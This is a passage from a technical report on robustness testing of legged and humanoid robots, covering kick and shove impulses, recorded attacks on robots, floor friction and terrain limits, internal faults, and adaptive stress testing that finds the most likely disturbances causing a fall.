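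Two reviews show how much the results depend on the kicker and the set-up. *Impact Force and Velocities for Kicking Strikes in Combat Sports* (Corcoran, Climstein and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 studies, with mean impact forces from 123 to 9,015 N and foot speeds from 5.2 to 18.3 m/s. Front kicks alone ranged from 467 to 7,790 N. Differences between people can't explain the whole spread. Some researchers used padded targets and others bare ones, and few checked whether their measurements were repeatable.

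Training has a large effect on kicking force. In *A Systematic Review of Dynamic Forces and Kinematic Indicators* (Vagner, Cleather and colleagues, 2023), elite fighters' front kicks were 38% more forceful relative to body weight than those of moderately trained men, and 140% more forceful than those of novices, although the novice figure rests on a single study. Foot speed varied much less, at 7.7 m/s for novices, 7 to 10 m/s for the moderately trained and 8.2 to 10.3 m/s for the elite. Experts therefore probably gain most of the extra force by putting more of the body behind the kick.

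Kicks differ in how fast the foot moves and how much mass is behind it. Among trained men, the roundhouse kick, which swings the leg in an arc, is 44 to 48% faster than the front kick but less forceful. *A comparing the strength of taekwondo turning and side kicks* similarly describes the side kick as putting more mass behind the foot and the turning kick as accelerating the foot more. Kicks that push straight forward are more likely to threaten a robot's balance, and they are easier to learn. According to Corcoran and colleagues, untrained people hit harder with such kicks after a single lesson.

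Roundhouse kicks tended to lose force as the kicker stood further away, but the loss was statistically significant only among novices, who hit 39% harder from close up than from far away. People slow down to hit a small target accurately, but a humanoid's torso is large and, in a shop, often motionless, so a kicker has little reason to slow down.

### What the robot would receive

A force plate bolted in place stops the leg completely, and the kicker can keep pushing against it. A robot starts moving as soon as the foot lands, so the leg doesn't have to stop, and further pushing has little effect once the robot is moving away as fast as the foot can move.

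Adamec and colleagues discuss this problem for blows to the head. They use a correction that treats the head and the striking limb as two colliding masses. If $m$ is the effective mass of the striker, meaning the mass that takes part in the blow, and $M$ is the mass of the target, a fixed target overstates the blow by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{m}{M}.$$

The factor is 4.3 when a 15 kg foot and leg hit a 4.5 kg head. It is only 1.4 when the same leg hits a 35 kg robot, because the robot is heavier than a head and moves away more slowly. For a punch to the same robot with an effective mass of 2.9 kg, the average for the untrained men, it is 1.08. The plate values therefore need correction for kicks but almost none for punches.

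The impulse of a kick can be estimated from the speed of the foot. The review of front and roundhouse kicks gives 7.8 m/s for the front kicks of moderately trained male cadets who practised Musado, a military close-combat system. Their kicking legs had an average mass of 14.1 kg. A leg of that mass moving at 7.8 m/s has 110 kg·m/s of momentum. If it hits a standing 35 kg robot and doesn't rebound, the two move together at 2.2 m/s. The leg keeps 32 kg·m/s of momentum, and the robot receives an impulse of 78 N·s.

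This calculation overestimates the impulse in one way and underestimates it in another. The thigh moves more slowly than the foot, so the whole leg carries less momentum than 110 kg·m/s. With an effective mass of 7 kg, the robot would receive 46 N·s. But the hips and trunk can also contribute. Dividing the cadets' 154 N·s by 7.8 m/s gives an effective mass of 20 kg, more than the leg itself, and the correction above then gives 99 N·s. A reasonable range for a well-executed front kick is 50 to 100 N·s, with 154 N·s as an upper bound for an average cadet. This bound depends on the accuracy of the plate data and does not cover stronger cadets, who exceeded the average.

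| Contact with a standing 35 kg robot | Impulse | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|
| Punch, untrained woman | 14 N·s | 0.4 m/s |
| Punch, untrained man | 21 N·s | 0.6 m/s |
| Accidental walking bump, for comparison | 33 N·s | 0.95 m/s |
| Two-handed shove, average man, 0.2 s assumed | 47 N·s | 1.35 m/s |
| Front kick, estimated from foot speed and leg mass | 78 N·s | 2.2 m/s |
| Front kick, uncorrected value from the fixed plate | 154 N·s | 4.4 m/s |

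A heavier robot receives a larger impulse from the same kick, but its velocity changes less. The estimate of 78 N·s for the kick rises to 86 N·s on a 50 kg robot, which changes its velocity by only 1.7 m/s. The correction also assumes a blow through the middle of a stiff body. *Physics of martial arts* models strikes on objects that can turn as well as move, which is closer to a kick that lands on one shoulder or hip. Impulse doesn't measure the severity of a kick to the ankle, which may deliver a small impulse and still topple the robot by knocking away the foot it was about to stand on.

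Corcoran and colleagues distinguish devices that move on impact roughly as a human body would from those that don't, and only 13 of the 32 studies that measured force used the first type. A better method would be to strike a dummy that has a humanoid robot's mass and proportions and is hung or balanced so that it can move away. This would be simple to do and would directly measure the delivered impulse, as well as how long the contact lasts.

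### Who attacks robots

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) lists earlier reports of people abusing robots, including a 2015 conference paper on helping social robots escape from abusive children. The adults in its list include a man who attacked a security robot in Silicon Valley, somebody who smeared another security robot with barbecue sauce, and somebody in Moscow who attacked with a baseball bat. These cases show that people of different ages have attacked robots in several countries, but they are not evidence about the balance of walking robots.

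The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that a passer-by kicked over a wheeled delivery robot at about midnight on a Saturday in March 2026. The robot had been in the city for 18 days. Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley, whose owner had no obvious stake in the robot, recorded the kick. Earlier that month, a pedestrian had sat on another of the delivery robots while it was working. A disturbance budget of only horizontal pushes would not include that kind of load. A person probably couldn't sit on a standing humanoid, but could hang from its shoulders.

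The humanoid in the Russian shop is weaker evidence than it first seemed. According to Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), a visitor to an electronics shop in Saratov offered the robot his hand, got no response and gave it a light, joking push. Seconds later the robot punched and kicked in his direction, and two employees struggled to stop it. Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* (2026) dates the incident to the end of August. The footage surfaced on 1 September, according to 新京报's *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026).

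The shop published the video itself, which led to suspicions of a publicity stunt. Viewers also found the woman behind the counter oddly calm (Jin, 2026, *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*). If the shop staged the scene, the person who pushed the robot was playing a customer, so the push is in doubt as well as the kick. The footage still shows what a push at the shoulder looks like, but it can't establish that customers push robots unprompted.

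Nobody has established why the robot's leg struck out. Open Magazine's *Push a robot, get a kick?* (2026) points out that a quick step to regain balance can look like a kick, and that the robot's model and level of autonomy are unknown. It could also have been under remote control or running a pre-programmed fighting routine. The balance explanation would be the most worrying for a tester, because a robot that throws out a leg to recover from a shove may injure the person who shoved it. Such a robot would pass a test that records only whether it fell.

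*Robot Vandalism* (2026) examines the burning of Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles in 2025, the vandalism of a Knightscope security robot in San Francisco in 2017 and the destruction of the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia in 2015. It argues that some of these acts were political or expressive and that researchers are wrong to treat all robot vandalism as senseless. If so, the risk of attack can change quickly with local events, and making the robot friendlier or steadier wouldn't remove the motive for such attacks.

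### How hard and how often

These cases prove that people attack robots, but none of them comes with a measured force. An incident can sometimes yield a lower limit. To tip a rigid robot over the edge of its wheels, a short kick has to turn it fast enough to lift its centre of mass past that edge:

$$J \ge \frac{\sqrt{2\,I M g\,\Delta h}}{h_F},$$

where $M$ is the robot's mass, $I$ its resistance to rotation about the edge of the wheels, $\Delta h$ the height that the centre of mass has to gain and $h_F$ the height of the kick. Suppose the delivery robot was a uniform 50 kg box, 0.5 m wide and 0.6 m tall. Its centre of mass would have to rise by 9 cm, and a kick half a metre above the ground would need at least 60 N·s. The dimensions here are invented, but the operator of a toppled robot knows the real ones and could do the calculation in a few minutes. The answer would be one of the first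 estimates of an attack on a robot outside a laboratory.

It is harder to estimate how often people kick robots. The delivery robots in Philadelphia were supposed to run for 12 hours a day. If there were 20 of them, they would have run for about 4,300 robot-hours in 18 days, with one known kick. The 95% interval for the rate is wide, from one kick in about 800 robot-hours to one in about 170,000, and a different fleet size could shift it several-fold. Kicks that nobody filmed would raise the rate, but the estimate is also too high because the case came to attention through the kick itself.

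Even a reliable attack rate for delivery robots might not apply to humanoids. People may be more reluctant, or more tempted, to kick something with a face and arms. The robot in Philadelphia was still out two hours after it should have stopped for the night. If most attacks happen late at night near bars, an operator could avoid many of them by bringing the robots in on time.

The people in the force studies also differ from those in the incidents. About half of the kicking studies included only men and 2% only women, and in two-thirds of them the participants' average age was between 18 and 30. Children appear in the field research on abuse, but not in the shove and punch measurements, and in only a few of the kicking studies. There is therefore little data on children for setting the disturbance budget of a robot in a school or shopping centre, even though they are among the people most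 likely to push or hit it. Children are lighter and weaker than adults, but they run, hit low, and may push in groups.

### Does a trained kick belong in the budget?

One reason to leave out a kick as hard as the cadets' is that they kicked under favourable laboratory conditions: they warmed up, practised, chose their own distance and hit a mat. Somebody in trainers who kicks a metal robot in the hip has reason to hold back. The cadets had also had three years of close-combat lessons, which few passers-by have. A determined attacker will kick again or fetch a bat, so a robot that withstands the first blow may gain only a few seconds. Training a controller for extreme forces may also make the robot walk worse the rest of the time, as happened in the work on force-capable humanoids.

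One reason to include it is that the cadets were soldiers who had a couple of lessons a week, not professional fighters. Novices move their feet almost as fast. A robot standing in a shop is also an easier target than any opponent in a combat sport, because it doesn't dodge or hit back. The robot in Philadelphia was kicked within three weeks of its arrival, and nothing suggests that the kicker was trained.

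Much of this disagreement goes away if the budget limits the impulse instead of specifying the type of attacker. A trained front kick is estimated at 78 N·s, slightly below the 83 N·s estimated for an average man's long shove, so excluding kicks as unrealistic while allowing shoves of up to 0.35 s would leave almost the same demand on the robot's balance. A kick does add a peak force of several thousand newtons, which matters for the casing and the joints, and it can be aimed at a wider range of heights.

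A limit of about 80 N·s on a 35 kg robot would also be informative, because the resulting velocity change of 2.3 m/s lies between the limits of the weakest (1.5 m/s) and strongest (3.5 m/s) of Lee and colleagues' four simulated controllers. The uncorrected plate value of 4.4 m/s exceeds all four limits. It describes a well-prepared, full-strength kick that can't push the target away, so it is unsuitable for testing whether a shop robot stays on its feet, but it could serve as the upper end of a damage test.

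Where a robot will be used may change how strong the test blows should be. Open Magazine mentions boxing at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Blows are part of normal work for a robot built for such events, so the strength limit in its tests should be based on the blows its opponents can deliver. Whether the manufacturer of a shop or warehouse robot has to plan for kicks is partly a legal question about foreseeable misuse.

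### Staying up or falling safely

Tests can reasonably require a robot to stay on its feet through the contacts it can expect in an ordinary week. A humanoid that fell whenever somebody nudged it would be useless, and possibly more dangerous than one that stayed upright. For harder blows, staying upright is less clearly better than falling. Recovering from a large push takes several quick steps, and in a crowded shop a 35 kg robot stumbling backwards at 2 m/s could knock over a child it would have missed if it had collapsed on the spot.

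A safe fall has to protect the people nearby first and the robot second. The robot would need to keep its arms and legs from swinging out, fall away from any people its sensors can detect, and slow down before impact. Shi, Lyu and Wang describe a self-protective falling controller for the G1 that addresses protecting the robot. This is the easier of the two problems because the robot can always locate its own head.

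Tests of safe falling need hard pushes too. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg robot drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 206 J. A kick that sets the robot moving at 2.2 m/s adds about 85 J, and the plate value would add 340 J. A robot that has only practised toppling from a standstill may land well after a gentle push but badly after a kick, which leaves it less time to get its arms into position.

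Allowing falls also lets a developer pass the hard tests by having the robot sit down at the first sign of trouble, even when it could easily have withstood the push. A tester can prevent this by setting two thresholds in advance. Up to the first, perhaps the 47 N·s of an average man's short shove, the robot has to stay up in a stated share of trials. Above that, up to a second threshold of perhaps 80 to 100 N·s, it may fall, but the tester measures what it hits and how hard. These numbers are for a 35 kg robot on open, level floor. No fall is safe at the top of a staircase, so an operator who can't guarantee that the robot will withstand a shove there should keep it away from the edge.

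## Ground conditions and internal faults

A shove that is harmless on open floor can send a robot down a staircase, so a disturbance budget has to limit the terrain as well as the force of a push over time. The terrain budget covers step height, slope, gap width, friction, softness, and how suddenly any of these may change from one footstep to the next.

### What building rules allow

Regulations already limit much of the shape of the ground inside buildings. Most of the US figures below come from the U.S. Access Board's *Floor and Ground Surfaces* and *Ramps and Curb Ramps*, which explain federal accessibility standards, and from eCFR's *Stairways*, which contains federal workplace rules. The figures for accessible stairs come from the City of New Ulm's *Accessible Routes*.

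| Feature | Limit |
|---|---|
| Abrupt change of level, accessible route | 6 mm, or 13 mm with a bevelled edge |
| Opening in the floor, accessible route | 13 mm wide |
| Carpet pile, accessible route | 13 mm |
| Ramp | 1 in 12 (4.8°); 1 in 8 (7.1°) for very short ramps in cramped existing buildings |
| Sideways slope of a ramp | 1 in 48 (1.2°) |
| Accessible stairs | Risers of 10 to 18 cm, treads at least 28 cm deep |
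| Standard workplace stairs | Risers up to 24 cm, treads at least 24 cm deep, 30 to 50° |
| Ship stairs in workplaces | Rises of 17 to 30 cm, treads at least 10 cm deep, 50 to 70° |

The budget for a robot that stays on accessible routes can therefore be much milder than for one that climbs to machinery. The accessibility rules cover kerb ramps but not kerb height, which an operator can measure along the robot's route with a ruler. Indoor routes are also worth surveying, because workplace stairs from before 2017 are exempt from the riser and tread limits, and no rule prevents a wrinkled mat or a stray cable.

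### When a foot must slip

Friction is harder to specify. The coefficient of friction, $\mu$, is the largest sideways force a surface can resist before sliding starts, divided by the force pressing the two surfaces together. The accessibility standards require slip-resistant floors but set no minimum value, because experts have not agreed on how to measure it. *State of science*, a review of research on slips, trips and falls at work, reports that readings differ significantly between friction meters. A friction limit therefore has to specify the instrument and the material that slid over the floor.

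Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured friction coefficients on ten pavements in Shanghai and found values of 0.35 to 1.10 when dry and 0.33 to 0.85 when wet (*A Non-Contact Method for Detecting and Evaluating the Non-Motor Use of Sidewalks*). The lowest wet value is below the Chinese minimum of 0.35 for ordinary pavements. Wet indoor tiles can be more slippery. *What Makes a Floor Slippery?* reports laboratory tests of six ceramic tiles with a rubber slider, which gave coefficients of 0.58 to 0.95 when dry and 0.15 to 0.58 when wet.

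The tile with the highest friction coefficient when dry, 0.95, fell to 0.15 when wet. In Shanghai, water reduced the friction of one permeable brick by 2% and that of one kind of stone by 35%. A tester therefore can't apply a standard reduction for water and needs to measure each floor both wet and dry.

Whether a foot slips depends on how much friction the step demands. If the foot pushes along the floor with force $F_t$ and into it with force $F_n$, it slips when

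$$\frac{F_t}{F_n} > \mu.$$

Beringer, Nussbaum and Madigan (2014), in *Temporal Changes in the Required Shoe-Floor Friction when Walking*, measured the ratio of the grip a foot needs to the force pressing it down in 36 young men walking briskly at 1.56 m/s. The ratio averaged 0.20 in the early part of the step, when a slip is most likely to cause a fall. A 50 kg humanoid with its full weight on one foot presses down with 490 N, so at the same ratio it needs 98 N of grip. The worst wet tile, with a friction coefficient of 0.15, can supply at most $0.15 \times 490 = 74$ N, so the foot slips.

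A controller can reduce the friction demand by changing the robot's gait. After the volunteers had slipped once on vegetable oil, their demand dropped by 12% to 0.18, although they walked no slower and took steps of about the same length. The slipperiest tile provides less friction than that, so a robot would probably have to slow down or shorten its steps as well.

A slope adds to the demand. For a robot walking downhill, if $r$ is the ratio on level ground and $s$ is the slope, the required friction is

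$$\mu_{\text{needed}} = \frac{r + s}{1 - rs}.$$

On a 1 in 12 ramp, the brisk walk needs a friction coefficient of 0.29. One of the tiles had a wet coefficient of 0.28, so a gait that just holds on level ground would slip on a ramp of that tile. That margin is too small to trust, though, because readings vary so much between friction meters. Standing still needs only $\mu = s$. On the worst tile, a standing robot slides once the slope exceeds 8.5°, whatever its controller does.

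A robot also needs enough friction to stay in place on the floor of a moving vehicle. *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists measured decelerations of up to 4.5 m/s² for cars and 0.9 m/s² for trucks, and pitch angles of about 12° for a large vessel in rough seas. On a level floor in the braking car, the robot needs a friction coefficient of $4.5 / 9.81 = 0.46$. On the tilted deck, it needs 0.21 before counting the deck's acceleration. These disturbances also last much longer than a shove. According to the survey, the commercial four-legged robot Spot drifted significantly while stepping in place aboard a ship, even in mild seas.

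A slip does not always lead to a fall. *State of science* cites an experiment in which people noticed slips shorter than 3 cm only half the time. The slip calculation predicts which floors the robot's feet will slide on, and the adversarial test then has to show whether the controller can recover.

### Falls on gravel and in mines

Field records show which ground conditions make legged robots fall outside the laboratory. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, held from 2019 to 2021, sent teams of robots to explore underground. *Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019) describes 10 to 15 missions by four-legged robots in a research mine over four days of the challenge's first round. All the long missions ended with a fall on gravel, a slippery surface or a dip in the ground. One robot crossed train tracks and walked 240 m, or about 2,400 steps of about 10 cm each, before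 it slipped on gravel.

Two years later, the winning team's four ANYmal robots finished the final without falling, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). Both the robots and the courses differed, so it's impossible to tell from the two records whether better control or easier ground explains the difference. The most useful evidence for a terrain budget would be measurements from the places where robots fell: the depth of the dip, the slope, and the friction between the gravel and the foot.

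Operators are well placed to collect such measurements. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes four-legged robots working on offshore oil and gas platforms, in mines and at nuclear sites. It also mentions two public collections of recordings, GrandTour and Sub-T, which cover places from city streets to forests and construction sites but are still smaller and less varied than the data for self-driving cars.

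Softness is the least developed part of a terrain budget. A tester could express it as how far a foot sinks under a given load, but Frey and colleagues report that current simulators can't model ground that gives way or vegetation that catches the feet. If the simulator can't represent mud, an adversary won't find the falls that mud causes, however large its budget, so physical tests have to cover them.

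### Ground that exists nowhere

Even when every limit comes from a measurement, the ground as a whole can be unrealistic. Suppose a simulator stores the floor as a grid of heights 5 cm apart, and the budget lets each height vary by 5 cm up or down. Each height is plausible by itself, but an adversary that sets every point separately can put a peak beside a pit, which gives a 10 cm drop over 5 cm, or a slope of 63°. It can repeat this until spikes cover the whole floor. Similarly, an adversary that controls friction can put wet tile under every left foot and dry stone under every right foot for as long as the robot walks.

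This is the spatial version of the force that reverses every 0.02 s, and a similar limit helps. If $h(x)$ is the height at point $x$, the budget can require

$$|h(x) - h(y)| \le s\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

for every pair of points, where $s$ is the steepest slope allowed. On its own, this rule would also abolish kerbs and stairs, because their edges are vertical. The budget therefore needs a short list of permitted edges, with limits on their height and spacing.

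Building rules already limit how much stairs and ramps can vary. US workplace stairs must have the same riser height and tread depth between landings, and OSHA's *Stairways* contains a similar requirement for each flight on construction sites. A ramp must keep the same slope along each run. The adversary should therefore use one riser height and one tread depth for a whole flight, and choose them together, because some combinations break the rules. For example, a 10 cm riser with a 28 cm tread gives a 20° stair, which is too shallow for a standard workplace stair. To include a faulty step, the tester can change one riser in an otherwise regular flight.

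The ground can change angle abruptly even where each slope is gentle. At the foot of a kerb ramp, a descent of 1 in 12 may run straight into a rise of 1 in 20 towards the middle of the road. This changes the angle under the robot by 7.6° within a single step, so the budget has to limit changes in slope as well as the slope itself.

Scanned terrain also avoids the problem. The adversary chooses the robot's starting position, heading and route but can't reshape the ground, so every surface in the test exists somewhere. However, the tests are limited to places that have been scanned, and the geometry of a scan is a poor guide to how soft or slippery the ground is. Jiang and colleagues show one way to record shape and grip together. They ran a friction meter and a laser scanner with a resolution of 0.15 mm over the same stretches of pavement, then wetted the pavement and measured friction again.

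Scans can also supply statistics for generating new ground. A common choice is half the average squared difference in height between points a distance $d$ apart:

$$\gamma(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\big(h(x+d) - h(x)\big)^2}.$$

On a real path, $\gamma$ is small for neighbouring points and grows with distance, whereas it is equally large at all distances if every height is independent. A generator constrained to match the measured curve will therefore produce varied ground without spikes. Because the curve is an average, it blurs steps and kerbs, so the generator still needs the separate list of edges.

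Friction sometimes changes abruptly, at a spill or where two floors meet. *State of science* describes a study in fast-food restaurants that measured drops in friction over 60 cm, about one human step. The correlations between these drops and how slippery people judged the floor to be were 0.34 and 0.37, only slightly higher than the 0.33 for average friction. This is weak evidence that sudden changes matter more than low friction, and the review calls for laboratory experiments. Until those are done, a few slippery patches the size of real spills are easier to justify than a floor on which every tile differs from the next.

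### Measured faults and stated faults

Realistic ranges should be easier to set for faults inside the robot than for shoves, because the operator owns the machine and can measure it. But many published ranges are not based on measurements. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a PM-01 humanoid to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along it and drop down again. Their paper includes some ranges that are based on measurements and some that are not.

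| Quantity | Value in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | Sags from 51 V under load, to 30 V at the lowest | Fitted to logs of real jumps |
| Joint heating | Only 20% of full torque is sustainable | Estimated from real failures |
| Error in laser distance readings | Standard deviation of 2 cm | Identified from the sensor |
| Zero error of each joint | ±0.035 rad | Stated |
| Motor strength and top speed | 80 to 100% of nominal | Stated |
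| Mass added to the torso | −2 to +5 kg | Stated |
| Friction | 0.3 to 2.0 | Stated |

The real robot completed 14 of 15 runs, but as with training pushes, that doesn't show that the stated values are realistic. The friction range stops at twice the coefficient of the worst wet tile. If the simulator draws evenly from the range, about half the values are higher than any Jiang and colleagues measured on pavement. Those measurements were for rubber soles on tiles, and the robot holds monkey bars with steel hooks, but the range applies to every part of the robot, including its feet.

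The zero error is the difference between a joint's true angle and the angle its sensor reports. The value of 0.035 rad equals 2.0°, which looks more like a round number than the result of a calibration. An error of this size is large enough to matter. On a leg 0.8 m long, it moves the foot by 2.8 cm if it occurs at the hip, and the same error at a knee 0.4 m above the ground adds 1.4 cm. An adversary would choose both errors in the same direction and move the foot by 4.2 cm, whereas independent random errors within the same limits typically move it by about 1.8 cm.

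Measuring the range would not be difficult. A technician could clamp the joint in a jig at a known angle and read the sensor, then repeat this across several robots, after falls and after months of use. The measurements would also show which combinations of errors are realistic, since errors from the same assembly step may be related. The ETH limit of 3° on orientation error is closer to this approach because a recording supports it.

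### Sensors and delay

Data sheets give the noise of a working sensor, but the worst sensor faults in the field are outright failures. A sensor failed in about half of the mine missions. Typically, the laser scanner shut down, probably because of its power supply, or the camera that tracked the robot's position lost track completely. If that was 6 missions out of 12, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 21% to 79%. This was an early field trial, so the rate should not carry over to a commercial robot, but the types of failure might.

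A sensor can also keep working while the map built from its data is wrong. In the first round of the same competition, an ANYmal's ground map became corrupted, and the controller moved the legs incorrectly until the robot could not continue. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes how the team then changed the sensor and installed a new controller that walked without relying on the map. A sensor budget should therefore include noise, complete data loss, and data that are wrong for several seconds.

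The harm from a delay depends on how fast the robot topples. For the simple model behind the capture point, an error in that point grows during a delay $\tau$ by a factor of

$$e^{\tau / \sqrt{h/g}}.$$

With the centre of mass at 1 m, the error grows by 6% in 20 ms, by 37% in 100 ms and to more than 2.5 times its original size in 300 ms. The formula applies to the data the robot needs for balance, such as its tilt, so the 300 ms without perception in the *SafeMind* test would be much less serious on a flat floor if the robot could still sense its tilt.

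According to Frey and colleagues, walking controllers typically run 50 to 200 times a second, so one missed update adds a delay of 5 to 20 ms. An engineer can find the real range of delays by logging when each sensor reading was taken and when the joint responded. The rare long delays matter more for the budget than the average delay.

### Weak joints, low batteries and loads

The battery model in the monkey-bar paper is a good example of a fault range with evidence behind it. All the joints share one battery, and the voltage drops as they work harder. If $S$ is the sum of all joint torques in newton-metres, the voltage settles at

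$$V = 51 - 0.0375\,S,$$

down to the floor of 30 V. During the jump on the real robot, the voltage fell to 34.7 V, or 68% of nominal. In the model, motor strength and top speed fall in the same proportion. The stated range for motor strength, which stops at 80%, would have missed this. Before Ongan and colleagues added the model, the jump drew so much current that the robot lost power.

Low voltage weakens every joint at once, and it does so when the robot is working hardest, for example while recovering from a shove. An adversary that weakens one joint at random would not reproduce this.

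Heat has a similar pattern. The paper tracks each joint's heating with a value $I$ that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\rho}{1\text{ s}} - \frac{I}{5\text{ s}},$$

where $\rho$ is the torque as a share of the motor's maximum. At full torque, a cool joint reaches the limit in 1.1 s. At half torque it takes 2.6 s, and below a fifth it never gets there. The value is a stand-in for temperature, not a measurement of it, but an engineer could check it on a test bench by holding a motor at constant torque until it weakens.

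There is less evidence on sudden joint failures. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes how research on four-legged robots has moved from a few fault conditions to wider sets of predefined joints, severities and failure types, and more recently to failures that did not occur in training. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests three increasingly difficult cases: the loss of one front leg, one hind leg, and both hind legs. These cases are useful for comparing controllers, but they do not show how often two legs fail together.

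Repair records could supply the missing fault rates. For example, 20 knee failures among 100 robots that each worked 2,000 hours would be a rate of one per 10,000 robot-hours. The records should also state how the joint failed, because a locked knee can still carry weight but a limp one can't. Two legs are unlikely to fail at once by coincidence, but a damaged cable or power board could disable both. A likelihood limit should account for how likely a fault is to coincide with a push on bad ground.

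Added load is the easiest fault range to justify, since an operator can weigh what the robot carries. The position of the load matters as much as its mass. A 5 kg box held 0.4 m in front of a 35 kg robot's centre of mass moves the combined centre of mass forward by 5 cm. That would be half the margin in the earlier example, where the robot's feet extend 10 cm beyond its centre of mass. The same 5 kg inside the torso would hardly move the centre of mass, so a range for torso mass does not cover a robot that carries boxes.

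### Carry on or stop

The controller should keep going through faults that are part of normal work, such as a sagging battery, a late sensor reading, a small zero error or a load within the robot's rating. Stopping for each of them would make the robot useless. For example, the monkey-bar simulation freezes one laser image in ten, and the sensor delivers ten a second, so a robot that stopped at every frozen image would stop about once a second.

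Other faults remove something the robot needs to move safely, such as its sense of which way is up or the use of a knee. A controlled stop is usually the right response to these faults, and a budget that requires normal walking would penalise a controller for behaving sensibly. The right response also depends on the robot's body and where it is. A four-legged robot that has lost both hind legs can drag itself along, as in the mixture-of-experts tests, which might be worthwhile in a collapsed mine but not in a shop. The ANYmal team dealt with the bad map by having the robot walk without it, which may be safer than stopping in somebody's way on level ground, but may not be on a staircase.

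A humanoid would fall over if it switched off its motors, so to stop safely it has to reach a stable stance, kneel or sit down while it still has the strength and sensor data to do so. When a joint starts to overheat, the controller has some time to shift weight off it. The computer loses power without warning, so protection against that has to be in place beforehand. Ongan and colleagues penalised low voltage during training, and the real robot did not lose power again in any trial.

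For each fault, the budget should state which response counts as a pass. If the robot is allowed to continue, the tester counts falls as usual. If it has to stop, the tester also measures how long it takes to detect the fault, how far it travels before coming to rest, and whether it can hold its final position. A robot that is required to stop when its orientation sensor fails, but walks for another minute, fails the test even if it stays upright.

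## Limiting the adversary by likelihood

A size limit lets the adversary use any disturbance within it, however rare. If the limit is 40 N·s, every push can be 40 N·s, even where only one bump in a thousand is that hard. With a likelihood limit, the tester assigns each disturbance a probability, and the adversary looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a fall.

The best-known method of this kind comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft come too close. They point out that in many fields an adversary can almost always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, leaving the other car no way to avoid it. Engineers learn little from such a crash, so adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely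 failure instead.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Applied to a legged robot, the method would work like this:

1. The tester builds a simulator that contains the robot, its controller and their surroundings. It only has to start a run, advance it one step at a time and report when it ends, so the adversary does not need to see inside the controller.
2. The tester writes down a disturbance distribution $p(x \mid s)$, which states how likely each disturbance $x$ is when the simulation is in state $s$. It can come from data or from expert judgement.
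3. At each step the adversary, a program that learns by trial and error, picks a disturbance. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether the robot has fallen.
4. The adversary collects a reward and adjusts its choices over many runs.

The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a fall} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

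Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. For aircraft, $d$ is their closest approach to each other, and for a robot it could be the degrees of tilt left before a fall. The search can use $d$ to distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run.

The logarithm penalizes unlikely steps heavily. The likelihood of a sequence is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. An adversary that maximizes its total reward has therefore found the most likely sequence that ends in a fall.

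This works only if the bonus is large enough. The adversary gains $R_E + d$ by causing a fall, but loses reward for using unlikely disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues want the gain to be large enough that any failure scores higher than no failure. A tester could instead keep the gain small, which would build a likelihood limit into the reward. With a gain of 10, the adversary would prefer an ordinary run to any fall whose sequence is more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely.

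The closest published example to a balance test is the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes an adversary that applies an extra force to the cart at each step. The adversary receives a larger penalty for forces that are less likely under an assumed natural distribution, and it succeeds if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track.

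In the aircraft study, the distribution came from a large set of radar data from US airspace. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot was assumed to take to respond to the first instruction. For the other 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether no collision was possible or the search had missed one.

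The likelihoods need careful interpretation even with good data. One collision had a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. Another, in which one aircraft turned fast while the other descended fast, had a density about 12 times as high, $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, yet the team judged that encounter very unlikely in operation. This may be partly because the encounters differed in length, at 36 and 48 seconds. A density is a probability per unit of whatever varies, so when sequences differ in length, switching from feet to metres can change which one looks more likely.

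The same team also built a version that compares two systems by running them in parallel and rewarding the adversary for making the new one fail while the old one survives. Before releasing an updated controller for a legged robot, engineers could use this method to find the most likely push that topples the robot under the new controller but not the old one.

### Two moderate pushes or one hard one

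Suppose, as an invented example, that the bumps a robot receives follow a bell curve with a mean of 15 N·s and a standard deviation of 8 N·s. About 10.6% of bumps then reach 25 N·s, so the chance that two in a row do is 1.1%. Only 0.089% of bumps reach 40 N·s. The two moderate pushes are therefore about 13 times as likely as the single hard one, even though they deliver at least 50 N·s in total. An adversary limited by likelihood would tend to choose the two moderate pushes, whereas a limit on the size of each push would lead it to choose the hard one.

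Many versions of adaptive stress testing don't use the logarithm directly. They penalise each step by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average in standard deviations:

$$M = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

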